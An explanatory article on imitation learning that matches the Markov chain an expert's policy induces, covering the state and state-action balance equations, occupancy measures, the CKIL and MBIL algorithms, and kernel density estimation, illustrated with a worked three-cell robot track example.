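# Imitation learning by matching induced Markov chains: the Markov balance equation

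## Imitation learning and the Markov chain a policy induces

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a program learns to perform a task from recordings of an expert. The expert may be a driver, a doctor, a person steering a robot arm by remote control, or another program that is good at the task but too slow to use in real time. People use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of how firmly a robot should grip a wet cup, which an operator can demonstrate but would struggle to write down.

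*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces imitation learning to the late 1980s and to early driving systems such as ALVINN, which turned visual input directly into control commands. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes modern large-scale robot control as relying mainly on imitation, and above all on its simplest form, behavioural cloning.

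In many environments, what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. An expert who follows a fixed policy in such an environment generates a Markov chain, and a learner that imitates the expert well should generate the same chain. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has developed a variant of imitation learning that also uses this property of the recordings, by training the learner to match the expert's chain.

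### A robot on a short track

A robot moves along a track of three cells, numbered 1 to 3, with a charging dock in cell 3. Its state, s, at each time step is the cell it occupies. It has two actions, left and right. Its wheels sometimes slip, so a command moves it one cell with probability 0.8 and leaves it in place with probability 0.2. A command to drive into the wall at either end always leaves it in place.

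These numbers make up the transition law T(s'|s,a), the probability of the next state s' after action a in state s. Here T(3|2,right) is 0.8 and T(2|2,right) is 0.2. States, actions and a transition law together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. The usual definition, as in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026), also includes a reward, a number attached to each action in each state. Many problems add a discount factor gamma, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by gamma to the power t. With gamma at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its original value. Recordings of an expert normally contain no rewards, but researchers also use the discount factor when they count visits to states.

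A policy, pi(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the expert heads for the dock a little carelessly, commanding right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1 in every cell. Call this policy pi_D. Running it produces a trajectory, an alternating sequence of states and actions, whose probability is a product with two factors for each step:

P(trajectory) = P(s0) × pi_D(a0|s0) × T(s1|s0,a0) × pi_D(a1|s1) × T(s2|s1,a1) × ...

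If the robot starts in cell 1, the chance that it goes right to cell 2 and right again to cell 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.52. The 0.9s come from the expert and the 0.8s from the track. A learner that has only the trajectories must recover the expert's probabilities from data that mixes them with the track's.

### Removing the choice of action

Once the policy is fixed, no decision remains. From cell 2 the robot reaches cell 3 if the expert commands right and the wheels grip, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It falls back to cell 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and it stays put with probability 0.2 whichever command it receives. The same arithmetic for the other two cells gives a complete transition matrix:

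| From | To cell 1 | To cell 2 | To cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Each row sums to 1. This is a Markov chain, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) defines as a sequence of states whose future depends on the history only through the present state. It is the chain that pi_D induces on the track. In general the induced chain over states has the transition law

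P(s'|s) = sum over a of pi(a|s) T(s'|s,a).

The sum merges the actions, so the matrix holds only their total. For example, the entry 0.92 for staying in cell 3 consists of 0.90 from commands to go right, which the wall blocked, and 0.02 from commands to go left that failed because the wheels slipped.

A second chain keeps the actions. Its states are pairs of a cell and a command, so on this track there are six of them. From the pair (2, right), the robot moves to cell 3 with probability 0.8 and stays in cell 2 with probability 0.2, and then the expert picks the next command. The possible successors are therefore (3, right) with probability 0.72, (3, left) with 0.08, (2, right) with 0.18 and (2, left) with 0.02. The general rule is a plain product:

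P(s',a'|s,a) = pi(a'|s') T(s'|s,a).

The policy is evaluated at the new state s', because the environment moves before the next action is chosen. Both formulas are standard in MDP theory, and Belomestny and colleagues give them near the start of their chapter on dynamic programming. The newer step is to treat such an identity, called the Markov balance equation, as a condition the learner must satisfy. In most control problems the state is a list of real numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than a cell number. The tables then become density functions and the sums over continuous quantities become integrals, but the reasoning is the same.

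The construction assumes that the expert's choice depends only on the present state. This does not limit an agent that maximises reward, since Belomestny and colleagues note that some policy of this kind is always optimal. The assumption is doubtful for a human demonstrator. A person reaching for a cup tends to commit to a movement and carry it through, so the next command depends on the last few as well as on where the hand is now. Park and Levine hypothesise that human demonstrations are highly non-Markovian, and they wrote simulated demonstrators that behave this way. On two manipulation tasks, policies that picked one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh demonstrations, whereas policies that committed to 25 actions at once could do the tasks. It is still disputed whether the failures came from the non-Markovian data or from errors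 that accumulate faster when a policy decides afresh at every step. Adding recent history to the state can in principle restore the Markov property, but Park and Levine point to earlier work in which history made policies worse.

### How often a policy visits each state

Many imitation methods compare policies by where they lead rather than by their transition laws. The quantity they use is the occupancy measure, the expected number of visits a policy makes to each state-action pair, with a visit at step t counting as gamma to the power t:

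rho_pi(s,a) = expected value of the sum over t of gamma^t × [1 if s_t = s and a_t = a, otherwise 0].

Summing over actions gives each state's occupancy. For the expert on the track, starting in cell 1 with gamma at 0.9, the three cells have occupancies of about 1.51, 1.78 and 6.71. These add up to 1/(1 − gamma) = 10, and dividing them by 10 gives a probability distribution. The dock's occupancy of 6.71 consists of 6.04 for right and 0.67 for left.

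*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on the basic result that, in a given environment, each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Dividing the occupancy of a state-action pair by the total occupancy of the state gives the policy's probability of choosing that action there. At the dock, the expert's probability of commanding right is 6.04/6.71, or 0.9. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly therefore also matches the expert's policy.

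### The imitation problem and the strictly batch setting

The learner receives a dataset D of expert trajectories. On the track this would be a log of cells and commands, without the 0.9 or the 0.8 that generated it. The goal is a policy pi close to pi_D. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) defines this as choosing pi to minimise the average of a loss L(pi_D(·|s), pi(·|s)) over states s drawn from rho_pi. The loss measures how far the two policies disagree in a state. The average is over the states the learner visits, not those the expert visited, and finding those states requires either running the learner or knowing the transition law.

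Imitation learning methods differ in what they use besides the expert's demonstrations. Some let the learner practise in the environment or a simulator. Others query the expert further or add recordings from less skilled demonstrators. The strictly batch setting allows none of this. Jarrett and colleagues define it as learning purely from demonstrated behaviour, with no reward signal, no knowledge of the dynamics and no further interaction. *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues, 2025) also excludes any dataset beyond the expert's own.

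The restriction fits situations in which experiments are dangerous or expensive. A hospital has records of how doctors treated past patients, but it cannot let a half-trained program try out treatments on new ones. A car that learned by trial and error would make mistakes in traffic. Jarrett and colleagues also give industrial processes as an example. Some projects are less constrained. In robotics, Gao and colleagues survey several methods in which a human operator takes over when the robot struggles, and the corrections are added to the training data. Where this is practical, the learner gets information about its own mistakes that a fixed set of expert trajectories may not contain.

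### Three established approaches

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. In its probabilistic form it minimises the average of −log pi(a|s) over the recorded pairs, which makes the expert's actions as probable as possible. It needs neither an environment nor a transition law, so it works unchanged in the strictly batch setting.

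Cloning averages over the states the expert visits instead of those the learner visits, because, as Jarrett and colleagues point out, it replaces rho_pi in the objective with rho_D, the expert's occupancy measure. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts is called covariate shift, and it is the main weakness of cloning. On the track, the expert's robot spends about 1 percent of its time in cell 1 and 89 percent at the dock over a long run. If a cloned policy commands right with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, its robot spends about 11 percent of its time in cell 1 and 62 percent at the dock. Few of the expert's records therefore come from a cell the learner often visits. In a larger environment, the learner may reach states that are missing from the log, and one error can lead to others. As Gao and colleagues stress, a low error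 on the recorded data does not guarantee success in use. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis still list covariate shift among the field's most prominent open problems.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, then uses reinforcement learning to find, by trial and error, a policy that does well under that reward. Ho and Ermon argue that errors do not compound in the same way because the inferred reward ranks whole trajectories rather than single decisions. However, many of these algorithms must solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they revise the reward.

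Adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced with their algorithm GAIL, trains the policy directly to match the expert's occupancy measure. A classifier learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy trains on a reward for pairs that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's. Each round of training requires new samples from the current policy, so the learner has to act in the environment.

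The second and third approaches account for the dynamics, but in their original forms they need an environment to run in or a known transition law. Researchers have adapted both to fixed datasets. According to Jarrett and colleagues, these adaptations rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform using data recorded from another and is itself a hard problem. Cloning avoids off-policy evaluation by ignoring the dynamics.

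### Origins of the balance approach

Rishabh Agrawal, Rahul Jain and Ashutosh Nayyar of the University of Southern California and Nathan Dahlin of the University at Albany proposed using the induced chain for this purpose. They wanted a method that needs no more than cloning does but still uses the fact that the data come from a system with Markovian dynamics. Their August 2023 preprint, *Conditional Kernel Imitation Learning for Continuous State Environments* (Agrawal, Dahlin et al., 2023), presented the first algorithm, CKIL. It estimates the transition law and the expert's state-action chain from the recordings, then looks for the policy that best fits the two together. The same four researchers presented a version of the kernel method at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, titled *Policy Optimization for Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*.

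Two full conference papers followed in 2025. In April, Agrawal and colleagues published MBIL in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. MBIL replaces the kernel estimates with neural networks and adds a cloning term to the loss. The kernel paper appeared in June at L4DC, a conference on learning and control, with its original title and a new analysis of how much data the estimates require (Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues, 2025). At the same conference in June 2026, *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to environments whose dynamics change after training. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar co-wrote every paper in the series.

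## What the Markov balance equation demands

Any policy satisfies the Markov balance equation for its own chain, since the equation describes how a policy and an environment combine. When the chain is the expert's, the equation constrains the learner to policies that reproduce that chain under the environment's dynamics. There may be one such policy or many, depending on the environment and on which form of the equation the learner uses.

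### Deriving the two forms

The state form comes from the law of total probability. To get from state s to state s', the expert must take exactly one of the available actions, so the probability of arriving in s' is a sum over those actions:

P(s'|s) = sum over a of P(a|s) × P(s'|s,a).

The first factor is the policy and the second is the transition law, which gives

P(s'|s) = sum over a of pi(a|s) T(s'|s,a).

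The state-action form starts from a state and an action together. The chain rule of probability splits the joint probability of the next state and the next action into two factors:

P(s',a'|s,a) = P(s'|s,a) × P(a'|s',s,a).

The first factor is again the transition law. The second is the probability that the expert picks a' in s', given the state and action that led there. If the expert's choice depends only on the current state, then s and a make no difference to it, and the factor is simply pi(a'|s'):

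P(s',a'|s,a) = pi(a'|s') T(s'|s,a).

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) prove the same result in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* for the whole history of states and actions, rather than just the last state-action pair. The policy and the dynamics don't depend on time, so the pairs form a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities at every step.

The algorithms do not use the state form, although it looks simpler. In the CKIL paper, Agrawal and colleagues reject it because the sum over actions makes it difficult to use. Their MBIL paper adds that the sum becomes an integral when actions are continuous. For a robot arm with seven motors, this would mean integrating over a seven-dimensional space of commands for every transition in the log. The sum also requires T(s'|s,a) for actions that the expert did not take in s, and a strictly batch dataset may contain no information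 about their effects. The state-action form needs only a state, an action, the next state and the next action, all of which are in the log. It is also a product, so its logarithm splits into separate terms for the policy and the dynamics, which is convenient for training.

### What the state form determines

In each state, the state form gives one linear equation for each possible next state, with the action probabilities as the unknowns. In cell 2 of the three-cell track, the robot can reach cell 3 only through a command to go right, which works with probability 0.8. The expert moves from cell 2 to cell 3 with probability 0.72, so it must command right with probability 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. The same calculation works in the other two cells, so the state chain alone determines the whole policy.

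Suppose a robot has three actions, A, B and C, which move it right with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and otherwise leave it in place. An expert who always plays B moves right half the time. A learner who plays A and C with equal probability moves right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is also 0.5. If this holds in every state, the expert and learner induce the same state chain without choosing any of the same actions.

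If only A and C are available, the ambiguity disappears. A chain that moves right with probability 0.7 requires

0.9 × pi(A) + 0.1 × (1 − pi(A)) = 0.7,

and the only solution is pi(A) = 0.75.

The difference is that B's effect is an exact mixture of the effects of A and C. In general, each action has a row of next-state probabilities, T(.|s,a), and the state form is guaranteed to determine the policy in s only if these rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the others. The number of independent rows cannot exceed the number of possible next states, so with three actions and two outcomes, the state form determines the policy only for extreme chains. For example, a robot that moves right with probability 0.9 must always choose A, even when all three actions are available.

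Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, writes the problem as a matrix equation at each state and reaches a similar condition on rank, the number of independent rows. When two actions have the same transition law in some state, one can recover at most their combined probability from the state data. Schur also considers the harder case in which the dynamics are unknown and the actions unrecorded, where a single demonstrator's state chain is not enough to separate the policy from the dynamics. For example, a 0.7 chance of moving right could come from choosing A and C in a 3 to 1 ratio, or from choosing equally between two other actions that move right with probabilities 1 and 0.4. Schur gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing, either because the set is faulty or because a viewer is using a remote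 control.

Two policies that agree on state transitions can still differ in which action caused each transition. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, measure this with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. They prove that when learner and expert face the same dynamics,

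gap in state-action occupancy = gap in state-transition occupancy + inverse dynamics disagreement.

The last term compares the probabilities of each action given the states before and after it. In the three-action example, the transition gap is zero, so this term accounts for the whole difference. After a move to the right, the expert's action was certainly B, while the learner's was A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1. These probabilities depend on the policy as well as the environment, as *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) points out. A model that predicts actions from pairs of states therefore does not generally transfer from one policy to another.

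Yang and colleagues show that the disagreement vanishes when only one action could have caused each transition. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, give a similar condition for recovering a unique policy, namely that transitions are deterministic and invertible. They warn that a range of policies can fit when transitions are random or several actions have the same result. A learner that matches the chain exactly doesn't need a condition this strict. Either A or C can produce a move to the right, but only one mixture of the two produces it with probability 0.7. Randomness in the environment doesn't prevent the learner from recovering a unique policy as long as the rows are independent.

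Even when the solution is unique, it is sensitive to estimation error if the actions' transition distributions are nearly linearly dependent. If two actions moved the robot right with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, an error of 0.01 in the estimated chain would change each action's inferred probability by 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. With actions A and C, the same error changes it by only about 0.01.

### What the state-action form determines

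The state-action form can be solved for the policy by a single division:

pi(a'|s') = P(s',a'|s,a) / T(s'|s,a), wherever T(s'|s,a) is positive.

On the track, the pair (2, right) leads to the pair (3, right) with probability 0.72 and to cell 3 with probability 0.8, a ratio of 0.9. No condition on the rows is necessary, because the chain includes the actions. An expert who always plays B now has a different chain from a learner who mixes A and C. The requirement is stricter than reproducing the expert's movements. If two buttons on a controller did the same thing, the learner would still have to press them in the expert's proportions.

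Several pairs can lead to the same state, and each gives a value for the policy there. From (3, right), the robot stays at the dock with certainty and commands right again with probability 0.9, so the ratio is 0.9/1, which matches the value from (2, right). These values must agree for a chain to have the product form, and Li and colleagues stress that not every Markov chain on state-action pairs has it. An arbitrary chain on the track's six pairs has 30 free probabilities (five for each pair), whereas a policy and a transition law together have only 15, three for the policy and 12 for the transition law. Li and colleagues also show that the long-run frequencies of triples (s,a,s') are enough to reconstruct both the policy and the transition law if the expert uses every action and the chain can get from any pair to any other.

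With exact probabilities, the state-action form fixes the policy in every state that the expert reaches from a recorded pair, but it gives no information about states outside the expert's support. Suppose an expert starts in cell 2 and always commands right. The robot never enters cell 1, so the equation holds whatever the learner would do there. A perfect copy of the expert would never enter cell 1 either, but a learner that occasionally commands left would, and the expert's chain contains no information about how to get back.

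Less obviously, the equation does not constrain the policy in states that occur only at the beginning of a trajectory. It constrains the action in the next state, s', and a starting state that the robot never re-enters is never a next state. The log contains the expert's first action, but the state-action form does not use it for this purpose.

In small discrete problems, the CKIL paper treats all successors of an unvisited pair as equally likely. On the track, this sets the transition estimate to 1/3 for each cell and the chain estimate to 1/6 for each cell and command. Dividing the chain estimate by the transition estimate gives 1/2 for both commands, which is a random policy rather than the expert's. The default is harmless if the loss counts only recorded pairs.

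Agrawal and colleagues describe inferring a policy from the two estimates as an ill-conditioned problem, so they add a regularisation term. Dividing by a small number is one way small errors can become large. If a transition has a true probability of 0.01 and the estimate is 0.02, the inferred probability of the action is half what it should be. When both quantities are estimates, the answers from different predecessors of a state will also differ slightly, so the algorithms search for the policy that fits best overall rather than one that satisfies the equation exactly.

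### Global balance, detailed balance and the flow constraint

In probability theory, the name "balance equation" usually refers to global balance, which is a condition on the long-run distribution d of a Markov chain:

d(s') = sum over s of d(s) P(s'|s), or d = dP in matrix notation.

A distribution d that satisfies this condition is stationary, meaning that if the states follow d at one step, they follow it at every later step. The transition law P is given, and we solve for d. For the expert on the track, the solution is 1/91 for cell 1, 9/91 for cell 2 and 81/91 for the dock. Belomestny and colleagues write the same condition for state-action pairs, with the product of policy and dynamics in place of P. The Markov balance equation gives the transition probabilities, and global balance determines their stationary distribution.

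Matching the stationary distribution over states does not guarantee a matching chain. An agent that commands right with probability 0.45 in cell 1, 0.95 in cell 2 and about 0.894 at the dock spends the same share of its time in each cell as the expert, but its policy differs from the expert's in all three cells, and its chain is different too. The stationary distribution over state-action pairs is more informative because it also shows how often each action is taken in each state.

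Unlike global balance, which describes the long run, the Markov balance equation describes a single step and holds whether or not a stationary distribution exists. In the MBIL paper, Agrawal and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that match stationary distributions, whose assumptions can fail when a fall or a crash ends an episode early. They argue that every recorded transition must obey the balance equation, including the last one in an episode. This needs some qualification, because the equation relates probabilities and a single transition can neither satisfy nor violate it. The state-action form also needs a next action, and a terminal state has none unless the programmer adds a placeholder.

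Detailed balance is a stronger condition than global balance. It requires the traffic between every two states to be equal in both directions:

d(s) P(s'|s) = d(s') P(s|s').

A chain that satisfies detailed balance is reversible, which means that its long-run statistics are the same forwards and backwards. The expert's state chain on the straight track is reversible because the robot can return to a cell only by the way it left. If the track is bent into a loop and the expert commands clockwise with probability 0.9 and counterclockwise otherwise, the robot spends a third of its time in each cell, so global balance holds with equal probabilities. But moves from any given cell to its clockwise neighbor make up 0.24 of all steps (1/3 × 0.72), while moves in the other direction between the same two cells make up only about 0.027 (1/3 × 0.08), so detailed balance fails. The Markov balance equation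 holds on both tracks, so it does not require reversibility.

The flow constraint applies to the discounted occupancy measure rho. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) gives a version that, in the notation used here, reads

rho(s') = p0(s') + gamma × sum over s and a of T(s'|s,a) rho(s,a),

where p0(s') is the probability of starting in s'.

The first term counts visits at the start, and the second counts later arrivals. The robot never starts in cell 2, so the first term is zero there and the expert's occupancy is 0.9 × (0.72 × 1.51 + 0.20 × 1.78 + 0.08 × 6.71), or 1.78.

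Every policy satisfies the flow constraint, including one that drives away from the dock at every step. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of all valid occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a flat-sided region defined by the linear flow equations. The constraint rules out impossible patterns of visits, such as starting in cell 1 and spending all the time at the dock. Identifying the expert's policy requires further information about the expert.

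The names overlap even within one research group's work. In their paper on changing dynamics, Agrawal and colleagues use "balance equation" for the flow constraint, written for triples (s,a,s'). This constraint keeps the expert's policy fixed while the dynamics vary, which excludes visit patterns that the expert could not produce under any dynamics. In the same paper, they call the identity behind CKIL and MBIL a "Markov balance relation".

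### Experts with memory and incomplete records

The derivation of the state-action form assumes that the expert follows one fixed policy, that this policy depends only on the current state, and that the log contains the full state. Each assumption can fail in real recordings.

No policy satisfies the equation if the demonstrator on the looped track repeats the previous command with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, whatever the cell. The robot can enter cell 2 from cell 1 by a clockwise command or from cell 3 by a counterclockwise one, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. From cell 1, the chain's probability of reaching cell 2 and then commanding clockwise is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the ratio is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. From cell 3, that probability is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the ratio is 0.1. The equation requires both ratios to equal the policy's probability of commanding clockwise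 in cell 2, which is impossible because they differ.

The pairs still form a Markov chain in this example, because the demonstrator remembers only the last command, which the pair includes. The product form fails, but adding the previous command to the state would restore it.

Occupancy measures are less sensitive to memory. If the robot starts in a random cell and the first command is equally likely to go either way, the demonstrator and a learner that picks each command by tossing a coin both visit all six state-action pairs equally often. Yet the demonstrator averages about ten commands in a row in one direction, compared with two for the learner. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states the general result that for any policy, including one that depends on the past, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same discounted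 occupancy measure.

That result depends on finite visit counts. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a counterexample without discounting, in which a policy chooses between two actions at random on its first step and always takes the first action after that, so it takes the second action 0.5 times on average. A policy without memory can't match this average, because it either never takes the second action or takes it infinitely often over an infinite run.

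The flow constraint also holds for demonstrators with memory, since it depends only on counts of arrivals and departures, whereas the balance equation assumes a demonstrator without memory. This weakens the claim by Agrawal and colleagues in the MBIL paper that the balance equation is the only fundamental relationship known about the trajectory data. But the balance equation can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the visit counts. It has no exact solution on the looped track, although with a finite log it would be hard to tell this mismatch from ordinary estimation error.

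A policy that changes over time causes a similar problem. Suppose the expert on the loop commands clockwise with probability 0.9 in the first half of the log and 0.5 in the second. The identity holds within each half but fails in the combined log. There, a clockwise command is more likely to come from the first half, so the next command is clockwise with probability about 0.76 after a clockwise command and 0.57 after a counterclockwise one. Pooling recordings from two operators with different habits has the same effect.

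An expert can also appear to have memory when the log omits a variable that affects its choices. For example, the expert might head for the dock only when the battery is low, while the log records the cells and commands but not the battery level. Earlier commands then help predict the next one because they carry information about the battery, even though the expert has no memory. Belomestny and colleagues treat such cases as partially observed decision processes, in which the policy may depend on the whole history of observations. If the missing variable also affects how the robot moves, the recorded cell and command no longer determine the probabilities of the next cell, so the transition law T is incomplete.

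In data with any of these failures, the previous state and action help predict the next action even when the current state is known. Researchers can check for this before they train a learner. The demonstrators in the CKIL and MBIL experiments were computer programs that chose each action based on the current state, so the experiments do not show how well the methods work on demonstrations that reflect human habits.

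## Estimating the transition densities from expert data

To use the state-action form of the balance equation, CKIL and MBIL need estimates of the expert's chain P(s',a'|s,a) and the transition law T(s'|s,a). A hat marks an estimate, as in P̂ and T̂.

In principle, P̂ would be enough, because summing P(s',a'|s,a) over every next action a' gives T(s'|s,a). With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral, and many density models have no formula for it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore estimate P and T separately from the same expert data. P̂ and T̂ can then imply different environment dynamics, and any mismatch causes an error in the policy.

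### Cutting trajectories into tuples

Both algorithms cut each trajectory into overlapping tuples (s,a,s',a'). If the robot on the three-cell track goes through (1, right), (2, right), (2, right) and (3, left), the log yields three tuples:

- (1, right, 2, right)
- (2, right, 2, right)
- (2, right, 3, left)

P̂ uses the whole tuple and T̂ only the first three entries. A trajectory of n pairs gives n − 1 tuples. No tuple may join the last pair of one trajectory to the first pair of the next, because the reset between them is not an environment transition. The algorithms then put all the tuples into one buffer and ignore their order.

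### Counts for discrete spaces

When states and actions are discrete, the estimates are relative frequencies:

T̂(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a)

P̂(s',a'|s,a) = N(s,a,s',a') / N(s,a)

Here N(s,a) is the number of tuples that begin with (s,a), and the other counts are defined similarly. Suppose 50 tuples begin with (2, right). In 39 of them the robot reaches cell 3, and in 36 of those 39 the expert then commands right. T̂(3|2,right) is 39/50, or 0.78, and P̂(3,right|2,right) is 36/50, or 0.72. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives 36/39, or about 0.92, which is close to the expert's true probability of 0.9.

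The accuracy of the estimates depends on how often the expert visits each pair. With 50 visits, an estimate of a probability of 0.8 is typically off by about 0.06. Estimates for rare pairs are much less accurate. In a log of 1,000 steps, the pair (1, left) occurs only about once, and with a single visit the estimated probability of each possible successor is either 0 or 1.

If a pair never occurs, both formulas divide by zero, so CKIL uses its uniform default. After a single visit, the estimate shifts from uniform to putting all its probability on the one observed transition. Adding a small constant to every count is a common way to soften this change.

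Agrawal and colleagues used counts for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the car's state, its position and speed, into a 15 by 15 grid. With three possible commands, there are 675 state-action pairs, so a full table for P̂ has 675 × 675, or about 456,000, entries. This approach does not extend to larger problems. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has a state of 17 numbers, so a grid with 15 divisions for each would have about 10^20 cells. The Markov property can also be lost on a grid, because two cars in the same cell may have slightly different speeds and move to different cells.

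### Kernel estimates for continuous states

Counting fails without a grid because a continuous state almost never occurs twice. CKIL instead uses conditional kernel density estimation, which counts nearby records as partial matches. The kernel K, here a Gaussian, is highest at zero and falls off with distance, and the bandwidth h sets its width.

The method starts from the definition of a conditional density as a joint density divided by a marginal one:

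density of y given x = density of (x,y) / density of x.

It estimates the numerator and the denominator by placing a bump on every record and averaging. For the transition law, this gives

T̂(s'|s,a) = [sum over l of K2((s,a) − (s_l,a_l)) × K3(s' − s'_l)] / [sum over l of K2((s,a) − (s_l,a_l))],

where l runs over the tuples. K2 measures how close each recorded pair is to the pair in question, and K3 measures how close its recorded successor is to s'. P̂ has the same form, with K3 replaced by a kernel K1 that compares next states and next actions together. The result is a weighted average of bumps centred on the recorded successors, in which similar starting pairs get more weight.

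Suppose a robot moves along a continuous track, and the log contains three records of what happened after a command to go right:

| Record | Position (m) | Next position (m) | Next command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | right |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | left |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | right |

Suppose the robot is commanded to go right at 1.1 m, and we want the estimated density of its next position at 2.0 m. With a bandwidth of 0.2 m for both kernels, record 1 has a weight of 0.59, record 2 has 0.41, and record 3, which is 0.9 m away, has almost none. At 2.0 m, record 1's bump around 1.8 m has a height of 1.21, and record 2's bump around 2.1 m has a height of 1.76. The estimated density is therefore 0.59 × 1.21 + 0.41 × 1.76, or about 1.4 per metre. If commands count only when they match exactly, P̂ for reaching 2.0 m and then commanding right includes only the first product, about 0.7. The inferred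 probability of commanding right at 2.0 m is about 0.7/1.4, or one half.

The estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.02 m, the estimated density at 2.0 m is practically zero because no record is close enough. With a bandwidth of 2 m, all three records count almost equally, and the density is about 0.2 and nearly flat along the whole track.

CKIL also gives each kernel its own bandwidth, so P̂ and T̂ may smooth the next state by different amounts. In the example, suppose P̂ uses 0.1 m for the next position while T̂ keeps 0.2 m. At 2.1 m, P̂ for a command to go left is about 1.6 and T̂ is about 1.2. The ratio is about 1.4, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

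Within each kernel, Agrawal and colleagues use Euclidean distance and the same bandwidth in every direction, so a difference of one metre counts as much as a difference of one metre per second unless the programmer rescales the variables first.

Far from the data, a Gaussian kernel does not produce the uniform default, because its value never reaches exactly zero. The nearest record gets almost all the weight, however distant it is. For a command to go right at 10 m, the example would predict a next position of about 2.7 m because record 3 is the closest, and nothing in the estimate would show that this prediction is baseless.

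Agrawal and colleagues chose kernels because the formula is explicit, needs no training and assumes no particular shape for the density. But each evaluation uses every tuple in the buffer, so with 1,000 tuples, computing T̂ once for each recorded transition takes about a million comparisons.

### The consistency theorem

In the CKIL paper, Agrawal and colleagues prove that P̂ and T̂ converge in probability to the true densities as the number of tuples n grows. This means that at any given point, the chance of an error larger than any chosen size shrinks to zero. The theorem has three assumptions:

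- The tuples are independent draws from one distribution. Its density is smooth, with bounded and continuous second derivatives, and so are the densities of (s,a,s') and (s,a).
- The kernels are symmetric around zero and have a finite spread, as Gaussian kernels do.
- The bandwidths shrink to zero as n grows, but not too fast. For a kernel over m numbers with the same bandwidth h in every direction, the square root of n times h^m must grow without limit.

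The bandwidth condition balances two errors. The bandwidth must shrink as the dataset grows because wide bumps blur the density, but if it shrinks too fast, each estimate relies on too few records and becomes noisy.

The proof shows that the numerator and denominator of the ratio each converge, so the ratio also converges if the density of (s,a) is positive. Where the expert never goes, the numerator and denominator both converge to zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that their ratio converges.

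Real tuples violate the independence assumption. Each one begins with the pair that ended the previous one, and neighbouring states in a simulation are often nearly identical. CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright, runs at 50 steps a second, so the 499 tuples from a full 500-step episode cover only ten seconds of one run. They contain much less information than 499 independent tuples would.

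The estimator can still be consistent when the data are dependent. Statisticians estimate the transition densities of Markov chains with the same kind of ratio, and this works if the chain keeps returning to all parts of its space with stable long-run frequencies. Many independent trajectories can also replace one long run. The theorem would need a different proof in both cases, and a single short trajectory meets neither condition.

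The theorem also covers only the densities. Deriving a policy from them requires a further optimisation, which can magnify small errors, and the policy must then perform well in the states its own actions lead to. It can fail badly there even when the fit on expert data is excellent. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some stable systems with smooth, deterministic experts, every smooth, deterministic imitator has a larger error in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The proof is not about the balance equation, but it applies to these imitators however they were trained.

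### How much data the estimates need

Consistency does not establish how much data is enough. The 2023 preprint left bounds for finite datasets to future work, and the abstract of the 2024 workshop paper still mentioned only asymptotic consistency. Agrawal and colleagues added a sample-complexity analysis to the 2025 conference version, whose full text and appendix are in their CKIL code repository. In *Towards Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal (2026) describes it as a finite-sample analysis of the transition densities, so, like the consistency theorem, it concerns the accuracy of P̂ and T̂ rather than the quality of the policy.

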